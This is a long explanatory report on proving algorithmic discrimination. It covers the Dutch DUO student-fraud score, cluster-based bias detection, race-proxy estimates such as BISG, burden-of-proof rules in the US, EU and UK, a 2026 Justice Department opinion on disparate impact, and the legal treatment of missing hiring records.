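DUO treated a score of 60 or more as high risk. Its staff then looked at other information, such as who else lived at the address, and chose students for home visits. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* reports that they also looked at social media. According to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection*, a change in the law had lowered DUO's burden of proof and allowed it to fine students as well as reclaim the money. Erasmus Magazine reports that a few conversations with neighbours were sometimes enough evidence.

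The designers relied on what they called experience and common sense. DUO never evaluated the system for discrimination, although employees and students' lawyers raised concerns. In June 2023, after journalists reported that DUO seemed to target students with a migration background, the education minister suspended the system and commissioned outside research. The accounting firm PwC confirmed the pattern, and in March 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination.

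At that stage, nobody had firm figures on students' origins. The findings relied on people's assessments of surnames. Surnames are an uncertain guide because the categories in official statistics depend on where people and their parents were born, and a student whose mother was born in Morocco may have a Dutch father's surname.

DUO therefore asked Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, for data on the students' origins. The office provided only totals, not individual students' origins. The totals covered five years between 2014 and 2022 and were rounded to the nearest ten, and the office withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people. A student counted as having a non-European migration background if they or at least one parent had been born outside Europe.

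Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit organisation, combined these totals with DUO's records. In May 2024, Erasmus Magazine reported the results:

- The score labelled students with a non-European background high risk twice as often as students of Dutch descent.
- Staff selected them for home visits 6.2 times as often as other students.
- Even among students whom the score rated low risk, staff selected them 1.8 times as often.

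The minister wrote that the bias seemed even stronger than the earlier research had suggested. If classifying students by surname had put some in the wrong group more or less at random, the earlier research would have understated the disparity.

An audit of the algorithm alone would have missed much of the problem. If staff had chosen at random among students with similar scores, the disparity in visits would probably have stayed much closer to the disparity in scores. Statistics Netherlands cautioned that the figures could not show whether individual officials were prejudiced. Work instructions could also have caused a disparity, for example by excluding student housing from home visits.

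In October 2024 a district court annulled DUO's decision to withdraw one student's grant, because a discriminatory risk profile had led DUO to investigate the student. The following month the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the algorithm was discriminatory. The minister then announced that DUO would reverse all decisions that relied on the system and repay the students, and the government set aside €61 million for compensation. By then DUO had scored more than 350,000 students.

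Amnesty International argues that the government's analysis was still incomplete. The government had not acknowledged discrimination by socio-economic status, although the score directly penalised vocational students, and it had not tested whether the criteria were objectively justified. The investigators could measure the disparity but could not settle whether it was justified, because they knew whether a student had misused the grant only where DUO had checked.

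### Looking for disadvantaged clusters without group data

Holstege and colleagues later used the DUO records to test whether software could have found the disadvantaged students without any information about their origins. Their method, unsupervised bias detection, sorts people with similar characteristics into clusters and looks for clusters that fare unusually badly.

They used the 2014 records of 214,599 students, leaving out those whose risk DUO had recorded as unknown. The method worked as follows:

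1. The researchers chose an outcome to compare, which was whether the score labelled a student high risk.
2. They set aside 20% of the records for testing.
3. The software put the remaining students in one cluster. It then repeatedly took the cluster in which the outcome varied most and split it in two, grouping students by education, age and distance from their parents.
4. It stopped when further splits would have made the clusters too small.
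5. The researchers assigned the reserved students to the nearest cluster and tested whether the differences persisted. They used a stricter standard of significance to allow for having made several comparisons.

Testing on separate records is important because software that searches for differences will find some by chance. Only after forming the clusters did the researchers use the totals from Statistics Netherlands to estimate how many students in each had a non-European background:

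| Typical students | Number | High risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Vocational students living near their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The cluster with the highest proportion of high-risk students also had the largest share with a non-European background. An investigator who found this cluster in 2014 would have had an excellent reason to ask Statistics Netherlands for help then, nine or ten years before the actual request.

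But the clusters alone could not have established that the score disadvantaged students with a migration background. The software sorted students by the same three facts that determined their scores, so it was almost bound to find clusters with different risk rates. It would have found them even if students of each origin had been equally common in every cluster. Only the group data connected the clusters to migration background, and the method is supposed to work without that data.

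The clusters also give a rough estimate of the size of the disparity. If the score labelled the same share of every group high risk within each cluster, the figures in the table would imply a high-risk rate of about 28% for students with a non-European background and 18% for everyone else, a ratio of roughly 1.5. Algorithm Audit compared students with a non-European background directly with students of Dutch descent and found a ratio of two.

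A disadvantage can also be spread across clusters. DUO's staff chose students with a non-European background for visits more often even when their scores were low. Clusters built from education, age and distance might not reveal this, because affected students could fall into the same cluster as their unaffected classmates. An investigator who finds no suspicious cluster therefore has little reason to rule out discrimination.

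Holstege and colleagues acknowledge these limits and present the tool as a starting point for human experts. It is most useful when an organisation has thousands of decisions, no group data and no idea which characteristics to examine. Once the investigator has used it to find the worst-treated cluster, they must obtain group data for the people in that cluster or, failing that, estimate it.

### Accuracy, consent and dignity

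A proxy estimate can be useful for a large population but unreliable for one person. If 100 applicants each have a 73% probability of belonging to group B and an investigator assigns them all to it, about 27 will be in the wrong group. In the tax study, 4.4% of taxpayers had an estimated probability of being Black of at least 90%, and 77% had a probability of 10% or less. Nearly a fifth, or more than 27 million people, fell in between. An investigator should therefore not use BISG to decide whether a particular complainant belongs to a protected group, especially when the investigator can ask the complainant.

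The method also covers only some kinds of discrimination. First names can suggest sex and, less reliably, age, but names and addresses don't reveal most disabilities.

Consent is a separate problem that better accuracy does not solve. Someone may deliberately leave a question about race blank, and an investigator who estimates the answer overrides that choice. Even people who gave their race voluntarily may not have expected this use of it. North Carolina's voters, for example, gave theirs to election officials, and researchers later used it to study taxes. Elzayn and colleagues limited the intrusion by having Treasury economists match the records in a separate, secure environment, excluding political information, and giving the other researchers only anonymised results.

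Some people may also find it demeaning for an official to assign them a race based on their surname and neighbourhood. The categories can contradict how people see themselves. For example, the tax study had to follow the census name tables, so it counted people who identify as multiracial, or as both Black and Hispanic, as not Black. Most people would never learn their label or have a chance to correct it.

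These objections are strongest when an organisation stores a race label in each person's file, and weaker when an independent investigator calculates probabilities, uses them for one group comparison and deletes them. Refusing to estimate race would also have left the people disadvantaged by the IRS's rules with much less evidence for a complaint, because the IRS did not collect race. Where a statistics office can supply totals, as in the Netherlands, investigators can avoid estimating anyone's race.

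### How regulators and courts have treated the estimates

The best-known American use of BISG is in car loans. Because Regulation B generally stops car lenders from asking about race, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) used BISG to estimate borrowers' race. The estimates supported a case against Ally Bank, which settled for $98 million in 2013, so no court ruled on the method. Critics objected that BISG overstated disparities, and studies of mortgage data partly supported them. In 2018 Congress cancelled the CFPB's guidance on discrimination in car loans made through dealers, but this did not forbid proxy estimates.

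Judges have considered BISG more directly in voting cases, where experts need to know how different racial groups voted. In *Clerveaux v. East Ramapo Central School District* (2021), a federal appeals court in New York upheld a ruling that relied on BISG estimates of voters' race. The decision helps anyone who wants to use BISG in a discrimination case, but an expert would still have to show that the method suits the applicants in question, and an opponent could point to the biases that Chen and colleagues identified.

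Regulators have disagreed about using estimates in routine testing. In 2023 Colorado's insurance regulator drafted a rule that would have required life insurers to estimate customers' race from their names and addresses and test for disparities. New York City told auditors conducting its bias audits of hiring tools not to use inferred demographic data. The restriction avoids false labels, but it helps explain why the published audits include so many people of unknown race or sex.

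In the EU, estimating someone's ethnicity can require a legal exception, just as it can when an employer asks about it directly. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data count as special-category data under the GDPR if they indirectly reveal a sensitive characteristic, in that case sexual orientation. The same reasoning probably applies to estimating ethnicity from a surname. The UK's data protection regulator likewise advises that an organisation handles special-category data if it processes names specifically to infer ethnicity or religion.

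## Who must prove what in a discrimination case

The outcome of a discrimination case depends on the investigator's figures, exact or estimated, and on the rules for which side must explain a disparity and who loses if the explanation leaves the judge undecided. These rules differ between the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, so the same records can win a case in one place and lose it in another. Courts also have rules for missing evidence, but the ordinary rules are easier to follow when every record has survived.

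### Producing evidence and persuading the court

The burden of production is the duty to put forward some evidence on a point. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the court on that point, and a party that fails to do so loses on it. In most civil cases, convincing the court means showing that the point is more likely true than not.

Suppose an employer says that its screening score predicts job performance, and files a short report from its supplier. If the employer has only a burden of production, the report may be enough, and the rejected applicant must then show that it is wrong. If both sides call experts and the judge finds them equally convincing, the side with the burden of persuasion loses on that point.

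Once the claimant has made an initial showing, called a prima facie case, burden-shifting rules move one of these burdens to the other side, and their effect depends heavily on which burden moves.

### Disparate impact in the United States

The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs* in 1971, and Congress wrote the steps of a claim into the statute in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, which the EEOC publishes with its later amendments, sets them out:

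1. The claimant must demonstrate that the employer uses a particular practice that causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by demonstrating that an alternative practice would serve the employer with less disparate impact, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

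Because "demonstrate" covers both burdens, an employer loses if the judge is undecided at the second step. The employer can avoid that step by proving that the practice did not cause the disparity.

Congress was responding to *Wards Cove Packing Co., Inc. v. Atonio* (1989), in which the Supreme Court gave employers only a burden of production on business justification and left the burden of persuasion with the workers throughout. Congress reversed this by requiring employers to prove the justification. It also told courts to apply the concept of an alternative practice as the law stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the ruling.

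Congress kept the requirement to show which practice caused the disparity, except where nobody can separate the parts of a decision-making process for analysis. The Supreme Court had defended this requirement on the grounds that claimants could obtain employers' records through discovery, and that the Uniform Guidelines obliged employers to keep data on the effect of their selection procedures. The Court conceded in a footnote that the canneries might have been exempt from some of these duties because their jobs were seasonal. The EEOC plans to end the Guidelines' record-keeping rules, which would weaken this defence further.

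In *Texas Dept. of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* (2015), the Supreme Court restated the causation requirement in a housing case. Excluding housing for the elderly, a Texas agency had approved tax credits for 49.7% of the proposed low-income homes in areas with the fewest white residents, but 37.4% in areas with the most. The Court held, five to four, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. But it called for a "robust causality requirement", so a claim fails if the claimant cannot point to a policy that caused the disparity. For example, the agency would not have caused the disparity if federal law left it little choice about where to approve homes. The Court worried that without this requirement, defendants would adopt racial quotas to protect themselves.

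Age claims, like those against Workday, fall under a separate statute that lets an employer defend itself by proving that the disparity came from a reasonable factor other than age. This is easier to prove than business necessity.

### Disparate treatment in the United States

Claimants who have no direct evidence of intent usually rely on the order of proof set out in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). Percy Green, a Black mechanic, said the company had refused to rehire him because of his race and his civil rights activity. The company cited his part in illegal protests against it.

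1. The claimant shows that he belongs to a protected group, that he applied and was qualified for an open job, and that the employer rejected him and went on looking for people with similar qualifications.
2. The employer puts forward evidence of a legitimate reason.
3. The claimant must persuade the court that this reason is a pretext for discrimination.

Only the burden of production moves to the employer. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the Supreme Court said that the burden of persuading the court of intentional discrimination "remains at all times with the plaintiff". It held that a court may infer discrimination if it disbelieves the employer's reason, but does not have to. A plaintiff can also win under Title VII by proving that race or sex was one motivating factor among several.

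### The presumption in EU law

The EU's equality directives apply the same burden-of-proof rule to direct and indirect discrimination. If a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume that discrimination occurred, the respondent must prove that there was no breach. The burden of persuasion moves to the respondent, so an employer must do more than offer a plausible reason. EU countries can adopt rules that are more favorable to claimants.

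In *Feryn* (2008), a director of a Belgian company that fitted garage doors said publicly that it could not employ "immigrants" because customers did not want them in their homes. A Belgian equality body sued without identifying anyone the company had rejected. The EU's Court of Justice held that such statements were enough for a presumption of direct discrimination. The company could rebut the presumption by showing that its actual recruitment did not match his statements, and an employer needs its hiring records to do that.

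*Seymour-Smith* (1999) concerned how large a disparity has to be. British employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job, and two women dismissed before then argued that the rule disadvantaged women. In 1985, when the government introduced it, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition, a ratio of 0.89, which is well above the American four-fifths threshold. The Court of Justice doubted that these figures alone showed the "considerably smaller percentage" of women that the law then required. But it said a smaller gap could be enough if it was persistent and fairly constant over a long period. It also told national courts to check whether the figures covered enough people and whether they reflected chance or a short-term effect.

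When the case returned to Britain, a majority of the House of Lords found that the gap had lasted long enough to count. The government still won, because it justified the rule as a way to encourage employers to recruit. Later directives replaced the old wording with a test of whether a practice puts, or would put, a group at a "particular disadvantage". Claimants can sometimes meet that test without statistics, but they will usually need statistics to challenge a scoring model whose workings are hidden.

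### Section 136 in the United Kingdom

Section 136 of the Equality Act 2010 adopted the EU rule and remains in force after Brexit. If a court could decide from the facts, "in the absence of any other explanation", that someone broke the Act, it must find a breach unless that person shows otherwise.

The claimant must first prove facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Royal Mail Group v. Efobi* (2021). Showing that they belong to a minority and lost out to someone from another group is not enough. For indirect discrimination, the claimant must show that a practice put both their group and them at a disadvantage. The employer must then show that the practice was a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

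*Essop v. Home Office* (2017) helps people who challenge opaque systems. Civil servants had to pass a test before they could be promoted. Minority candidates passed at 40.3% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain why the pass rates differed, but they did have to show that their own disadvantage was caused by the test and not by something else, such as failing to turn up for it.

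### One hiring case under three laws

In the earlier example, an employer's software advanced 180 of 600 applicants from group A and 88 of 400 from group B. Here, A and B are ethnic groups. A member of group B scored 68 against a pass mark of 70, and she claims that the pass mark has a disparate impact or, in Europe, that it discriminates indirectly.

| Point to prove | Records needed | Who probably holds them | US | EU | UK |
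|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employer applied a particular practice | Pass mark, settings and model version for her vacancy | Employer; supplier for the version | Claimant | Claimant | Claimant |
| It disadvantaged group B | Everyone assessed, results at each stage, group labels | Employer; supplier for the scores | Claimant | Claimant, to the level of a presumption | Claimant |
| It affected her | Her score and result | Employer or supplier | Claimant | Claimant | Claimant |
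| The practice is justified | Job description, validation study, later performance of people hired | Employer and supplier | Employer | Employer | Employer |
| Another method would do | Scores at other pass marks; accuracy and cost of other methods | Employer and supplier | Claimant | Employer must show that the practice was necessary | Employer must show that it was proportionate |

The applicant may have only her rejection email. But with complete records, she can prove the first three points. Her lawyers can show that the pass mark produced the 30% and 22% rates before any recruiter intervened, and that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

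The employer relies on its supplier's study of 500 payroll clerks at other companies, in which clerks with higher scores made fewer errors. The applicant's expert replies that those clerks did different work. If the judge cannot decide which side is right, the employer loses under all three laws, though the applicant would have lost under *Wards Cove*, before Congress changed the rule.

Now suppose the study convinces the judge. The applicant proposes lowering the pass mark to 60 and adding a short work test. Judging from the records, this would advance 165 members of group A (27.5%) and 103 of group B (25.8%), a ratio of 0.94, and identify equally good clerks. It would cost $20,000 a year. In the United States, she has to persuade the court that this alternative would serve the employer's needs, and its cost counts against her. In the EU and the UK, the employer has to explain why it needed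 the stricter pass mark, and saving money is not normally enough justification by itself.

A disparate treatment claim would depend on different records. Suppose recruiters made exceptions for 12 members of group A who scored between 65 and 69, but for nobody in group B. In the United States, the employer meets its burden of production by citing the applicant's score, which was below 70. The exceptions are good evidence of pretext, but if the judge remains unsure why the recruiters made them, the applicant loses. In the EU and the UK, the exceptions would probably be enough to shift the burden of persuasion. The employer would then lose unless it could prove that ethnicity had played no part, and it would need a reliable record of each recruiter's reasons to do so.

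### The Justice Department's opinion

In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281 to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). Andrea Lucas, the EEOC chair, later asked the Justice Department whether the EEOC's approach to disparate impact was constitutional. On 9 June 2026, the department's Office of Legal Counsel replied that the approach was unconstitutional.

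#### The constitutional argument

The Office starts from the rule that the government may not discriminate by race or pressure others to do so. It then argues, as Gail Heriot does in *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal* (2020), that almost every hiring method has a disparate impact on some group. If employers can be liable for a disparate impact regardless of their likely intent, they have a reason to base decisions on race to avoid lawsuits.

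Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated by doing so, because it had no strong basis in evidence to think it would lose such a claim. The Court did not decide whether disparate impact liability is constitutional. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing only for himself, said the Court would eventually have to.

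The Office reads the 1991 provisions narrowly instead of concluding that they are void. It treats them as a way to "smoke out" practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It takes this approach from *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The narrow reading would matter especially for software, because a model's effects are hard to trace to anyone's intent.

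#### The three corrections

| Issue | The 1991 Act | The Office's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Business necessity | The employer must prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | The practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose; courts presume that hiring requirements are job-related |
| Causation | The claimant must prove that a particular practice causes the disparity | The claimant must also allege facts showing this at the start of the case, and rule out external factors and the employer's other practices |
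| Alternatives | A second way to win if the employer justifies the practice | A requirement in every case; the alternative must be equally effective, including in cost |

With each correction, the applicant who scored 68 would need more evidence. To defeat the presumption, she would have to show that the score has no plausible connection with payroll work. The employer might never have commissioned a study that could help her, because the Office also rejects the Uniform Guidelines' rules on validation. It complains that the rules list 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study that tests statistically whether a score predicts performance.

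The causation rule would affect her first, because she would have to allege facts about how the pass mark affected each group before discovery gave her access to the employer's files. A published bias audit might help, if one existed. Her alternative would probably fail because of its $20,000 cost, since the Office thinks a claimant should lose if an alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable.

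#### The counterarguments

Critics say the Office has misdescribed the law it attacks. The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026) points out that the statute forbids unjustified practices, not statistical disparities alone. The legal scholars Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that the Office mischaracterises the standard of proof, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). Title VII also forbids employers to adjust test scores or set different pass marks by race, even in response to a disparity.

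The Office could reply that an employer can choose a different test because of its racial results without openly treating anyone differently. New Haven's decision shows that employers can face real pressure to do so. But according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a group of former EEOC leaders object that the Office identifies no evidence for its claim about employers' behaviour. They add that the majority in *Ricci* had already resolved the conflict between the two kinds of claim. Under *Ricci*, an employer needs strong evidence that it would lose a disparate impact case before it may take race into account to avoid one.

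The correction on business necessity has the weakest support. The Office presumes that aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements are job-related, yet in *Griggs* the Supreme Court struck down an intelligence test and a high school requirement. Even in *Wards Cove*, which favoured employers, the Court asked whether a practice served legitimate goals "in a significant way" and warned that a lower standard would permit discrimination through spurious practices. The Office relies on *Inclusive Communities* for the idea that a practice need only be "reasonable". But the Court used that word to describe a measurement of job performance, and said in the same sentence that housing authorities and developers may keep a policy if they can "prove it is necessary to achieve a valid interest".

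The statute gives the claimant two ways to win, joined by "or", but the Office makes the second, showing an alternative, a condition of the first. The Office can cite a passage in *Inclusive Communities* that requires a court to find an available alternative before it rejects a business justification, but that passage is hard to reconcile with the statute's wording.

The Office's position on causation is better supported, because *Inclusive Communities* also requires a claimant to allege facts showing a causal connection at the start of a case. The disagreement is more about how much detail a court can fairly expect from someone who has not yet seen the records.

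*Callais* is the Office's best recent authority, but the National Women's Law Center considers it irrelevant because it concerned voting. A court might still extend the case's reasoning to employment, but it would have to explain why it was narrowing a statute in which Congress used the words "disparate impact" and assigned each burden of proof.

The Office would still let courts infer intent from statistics and other circumstances, so some criticism of its opinion goes too far. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026), for example, quotes Regan Rush, a former Justice Department lawyer, as saying the opinion treats discrimination as existing only "when someone openly admits to it".

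### Whom the opinion binds

Epstein Becker Green (2026), a law firm that advises employers, says the opinion binds only the EEOC, which asked for it. The National Women's Law Center says it affects the executive agencies that enforce the relevant laws. Both agree that it does not bind courts. In March 2026, for example, a federal court in California rejected the Office's interpretation of the law on funding the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

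Applicants can still bring private claims because Congress gave individuals their own right to sue under Title VII, and an agency's decision not to enforce the statute does not remove that right. They must first file a charge with the EEOC. Crowell & Moring expects the agency to respond to disparate impact charges by immediately issuing right-to-sue letters, which allow people to go to court. These applicants would then have to sue without an EEOC investigation, in which the agency could have subpoenaed the employer's records.

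The Office of Legal Counsel also says in the opinion that it did not consider disparate impact under the age discrimination statute, and that the Constitution does not treat age as it treats race. The opinion therefore gives Workday no direct help against the age collective, though the company could use its reasoning against Derek Mobley's race claim.

Several states have strengthened their own discrimination laws, which are separate from Title VII. Epstein Becker Green reports that New York and New Jersey expanded disparate impact liability in December 2025, and that Illinois and Maryland passed bills to codify it. California, Colorado, Massachusetts and Minnesota already recognised disparate impact claims.

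Law360's *Employment Authority* reports that a disparate impact case is on its way to the Supreme Court and may affect employment law. A ruling that only reinterpreted a federal statute would leave state laws intact. But the constitutional guarantee of equal protection also binds the states, so a ruling based on the Office's constitutional argument could threaten their laws on race.

Employers are deciding what to test and record without knowing which standard a court will eventually apply. In Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), labour economists say that fewer new clients have sought broad audits in recent years. Stefanie Camfield, a lawyer who advises employers, warns in the same article that courts are unlikely to hear many disputes over today's decisions until after Trump's term ends. By then a new administration may have returned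 to the old enforcement policy, and an employer that stopped testing its software in 2026 would have little evidence to justify using it.

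## What the law infers from missing records

If an employer never tested its software or no longer has the scores, a court may have to decide a question without any record that would settle it. By default, the party with the burden of persuasion on that question loses on it. A court may instead draw an adverse inference, a conclusion against a party based on its failure to keep or produce evidence. Courts and legislators can also shift the burden of proof to the party responsible for the missing record. They often decide whether to do this based on why the record is missing.

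### Four reasons for a gap

Suppose the applicant who scored 68 against a pass mark of 70 sues the employer. Her lawyer asks for everyone's scores and ethnicity, and the employer replies that it has neither. There are four possible explanations:

- The employer never collected the data. It did not ask about ethnicity, and its software showed scores without storing them.
- It deleted the data lawfully, 14 months after rejecting her, when the federal one-year retention period had ended and nobody had complained.
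- It lost the data in breach of a retention duty, for example by deleting all scores after six months.
- It destroyed the data after a dispute was foreseeable. Her lawyer had written to allege discrimination on day 100, and the scores disappeared on day 183.

These explanations can overlap. Deleting the scores on day 183 also broke the one-year rule. An employer that destroys data after a lawyer's letter may have forgotten to switch off a deletion program or may have wanted to hide the scores, and US law treats these two cases very differently.

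### Rule 37(e) and the need for intent

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic evidence in US federal courts. It applies if three conditions are met:

1. The party should have preserved the information because it anticipated litigation or was already involved in it.
2. The party lost the information because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it.
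3. Nobody can restore the information or replace it from another source.

If the supplier still has a copy of the scores, the third condition is not met and the applicant has to obtain it. If the scores are gone and their loss harms her case, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". For example, the court might let her tell the jury about the loss, or stop the employer's witnesses from describing what the scores showed.

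A court may go further only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the information. It may then presume that the information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume the same, or decide the case against that party. The committee that drafted the intent requirement in 2015 reasoned that people who destroy evidence on purpose probably expect it to hurt them, whereas evidence lost through carelessness could have helped either side.

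The change mattered most where carelessness had been enough to justify an adverse inference. *Second Circuit Sets State of Mind and Burden of Proof* quotes the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, as saying that before 2015 a party could obtain the inference if its opponent had negligently lost evidence. In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), that court held that a party seeking the inference for lost electronic evidence must now prove intent, but only by the ordinary standard of more likely than not.

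Under this rule, the applicant will probably get no adverse inference if the employer merely forgot to stop its deletion program. She has a much better chance if someone shortened the deletion period from twelve months to six the week after her lawyer wrote. An investigator should therefore ask for the history of the deletion settings as well as the deleted data.

Rule 37(e) gives a plaintiff no remedy for data the employer never collected, or for data it lawfully deleted before anyone could foresee a dispute. The rule also does not automatically apply when the employer breaks a retention requirement. The drafting committee noted that a separate legal duty to keep information does not necessarily create a duty to preserve it for a particular lawsuit.

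### When an employer breaks a record-keeping rule

Appeals courts have disagreed about whether breaking the EEOC's retention rule is enough to justify an inference. In *Hicks v. Gates Rubber Company* (1987), a Black security guard, Marguerite Hicks, alleged racial and sexual harassment and a retaliatory dismissal. The company argued that she had performed poorly, citing clock charts that recorded when guards reached each point on their rounds. It had routinely destroyed many of the other charts and the guards' daily reports.

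The company argued that these were performance records for its insurer, not personnel records. The Tenth Circuit, which covers Colorado and five other states, rejected this argument because the company's security manager had testified that it used them to discipline guards. An employer might similarly call a scoring log an engineering record, but if the employer rejected people because of those scores, then by the same reasoning the log is probably a hiring record.

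The Tenth Circuit gave Hicks a presumption that the destroyed documents "would have bolstered her case", although the evidence did not show bad faith. It left the trial judge to decide whether the company had rebutted the presumption. The trial court again ruled for the company, and the case returned to the Tenth Circuit.

The same court read the presumption narrowly in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Jetstream Ground Services, Inc.* (2017). Muslim women said an aircraft-cleaning company had refused to hire them because they wore hijabs. A year into the exchange of evidence, the company began to argue that it had followed a supervisor's recommendations, but its staff had not kept their original notes of them. The women wanted the judge to tell the jury to assume the missing notes showed that the supervisor had recommended them.

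Judge Harris Hartz assumed that the company had broken the retention rule but upheld the trial judge's refusal, because the women had conceded that nobody destroyed the notes in bad faith. Hartz added that any presumption would have disappeared once the company produced contrary evidence, and one employee's testimony that she had not changed the list was enough. By that reasoning, an employer that lost its pass marks might dispel the presumption by having a manager testify that every applicant faced the same pass mark.

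The Second Circuit was more generous in *Byrnie v. Town of Cromwell* (2001). Robert Byrnie, a 64-year-old art teacher who had taught high school for more than 21 years, lost a part-time job to a 42-year-old woman who had not taught art at that level. He complained to a state agency, and the school board's lawyers based their answer on a memorandum the school's principal had written from notes that later disappeared. Public Personnel Law's *Destruction of records that may be relevant in pending litigation* (2011) quotes the court's conclusion that breaking the EEOC's rule "can amount to a breach of duty" that justifies an adverse inference.

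The Second Circuit revived Byrnie's disparate treatment claims but dismissed his disparate impact claims. It rejected his argument that he could not identify the practice behind the small number of male teachers because the board had destroyed the documents. An inference about one appointment may cast doubt on the employer's explanation for it, but it does little to identify a practice that affects a whole group.

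It is unclear how much of the ruling still applies to electronic records. Rule 37(e) clearly requires intent if the employer should have preserved the records for litigation. If the employer broke the EEOC's rule before any dispute was foreseeable, a claimant could argue that the older cases apply instead of Rule 37(e). But Hartz saw no reason to treat the duty under the EEOC's rule differently from the duty to preserve records for litigation, and the Fifth Circuit, in *Caparotta v. Entergy*, also required bad conduct before a jury could infer that destroyed documents were unfavourable. It treated whether a jury may hear about an accidental loss as a separate question.

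If the missing data are group labels, even an applicant who obtains an inference can't be sure what impact ratio the court will assume. In the earlier example with 200 unlabelled people, the possible ratios ran from 0.43 to 1.47. A court could use 0.43, the worst case for the employer, or assume only that the ratio was below four fifths, and none of these rulings settles which it should do.

### The Guidelines' inference from uncollected data

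Under section 4(D) of the Uniform Guidelines, enforcement agencies may infer that a selection process has an adverse impact on a group if the employer never collected, or did not keep, the impact data that the Guidelines call for. The group must also be underrepresented in that kind of job compared with the relevant labour market or, for internal promotions, the employer's own workforce.

Suppose group B makes up 40% of the qualified payroll clerks in the area but only 22% of the employer's clerks. If the employer kept no data on applicants, the EEOC could infer that its selection process caused the gap. If group B made up 40% of the employer's clerks, the EEOC could not draw that inference, even though the software might still be rejecting group B more often. For instance, a large recruitment drive in group B's neighbourhoods could bring in enough extra applicants to offset the higher rejection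 rate.

The EEOC may soon withdraw this inference as part of its plans to rescind the Guidelines, and it is unlikely to use the inference in the meantime because it now avoids disparate impact cases. In a June 2026 opinion, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel objected that a neighbouring provision makes employers find the specific cause of a disparity, when the claimant should have to prove it. The inference is open to the same objection because it spares the claimant from proving even the disparity.

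The rule tells agencies what they may infer and does not bind courts, so it was never meant for private applicants to use. Applicants would still benefit from the data it encourages employers to keep. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that advises employers, warned in 2026 that employers who purge records because a federal rule has lapsed could still be sanctioned for destroying evidence and could lose their best defence.

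### Processes that nobody can take apart

Under an exception in Title VII, a claimant can challenge a whole decision-making process as one practice if its elements are "not capable of separation for analysis." This could help claimants when the employer knows whom it rejected but has no record of whether the software or a recruiter made the choice.

Congress may not have had lost records in mind. The one document it designated as legislative history for this provision, an interpretive memorandum, gives the example of height and weight requirements that were inseparable because an employer used them together to measure strength. But the statute does not limit the reasons why elements may be inseparable, and the Supreme Court originally justified requiring claimants to identify a specific practice by assuming that employers' records would be available. If they are not, much of that justification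 no longer applies.

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that an employer would not know what it had to justify unless a specific practice were identified. Congress accepted that practical difficulty when it wrote the exception. An employer can try to justify its whole process, or use whatever records it has to show that one part did not cause the disparity.

The exception does not depend on fault, so it could apply for any of the four reasons. But the claimant must still show that the overall process had a disparate impact, which she cannot do if the records of rejected applicants or their groups are missing too. *Byrnie* also suggests that courts may be reluctant to excuse a claimant merely because the employer destroyed the documents she needed.

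### California's rule on testing

The employment regulations that the California Civil Rights Department enforces also make evidence of anti-bias testing, "or the lack of evidence", relevant to a claim that an automated decision system discriminated and to any defence. A court can consider how good, recent and broad the testing was, what it found, and how the employer responded to the findings.

The rule does not require testing or shift the burden of proof. An employer that never tested its software can still win, for example by using complete records to show that there was no disparity. But an employer that tests its software, finds an impact ratio of 0.6 and does nothing risks liability, because its response to the result is also relevant.

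An employer that says it tested the software but deleted the results may be able to prove that it paid for an audit, but not what the audit found. Deleting the results after a complaint suggests that they were unfavourable, whereas deleting them lawfully after four years has an innocent explanation.

The US responses that depend on the reason for the gap compare as follows:

| Response | Never collected | Lawfully deleted | Lost in breach of a retention duty | Destroyed after a dispute was foreseeable |
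|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 37(e) | None | None | None, unless litigation was also foreseeable | Measures to cure the harm; adverse inference only with intent |
| Case law on the EEOC's retention rule | None, because the rule covers only records an employer makes or keeps | None | Possible inference in the Second Circuit; elsewhere courts may require bad faith | Rule 37(e) for electronic records; for paper, as for a breach |
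| Guidelines, section 4(D) | Agencies may infer adverse impact if the group is under-represented | None, unless the Guidelines still called for the data | As for uncollected data, if the lost data showed impact | As for a breach |
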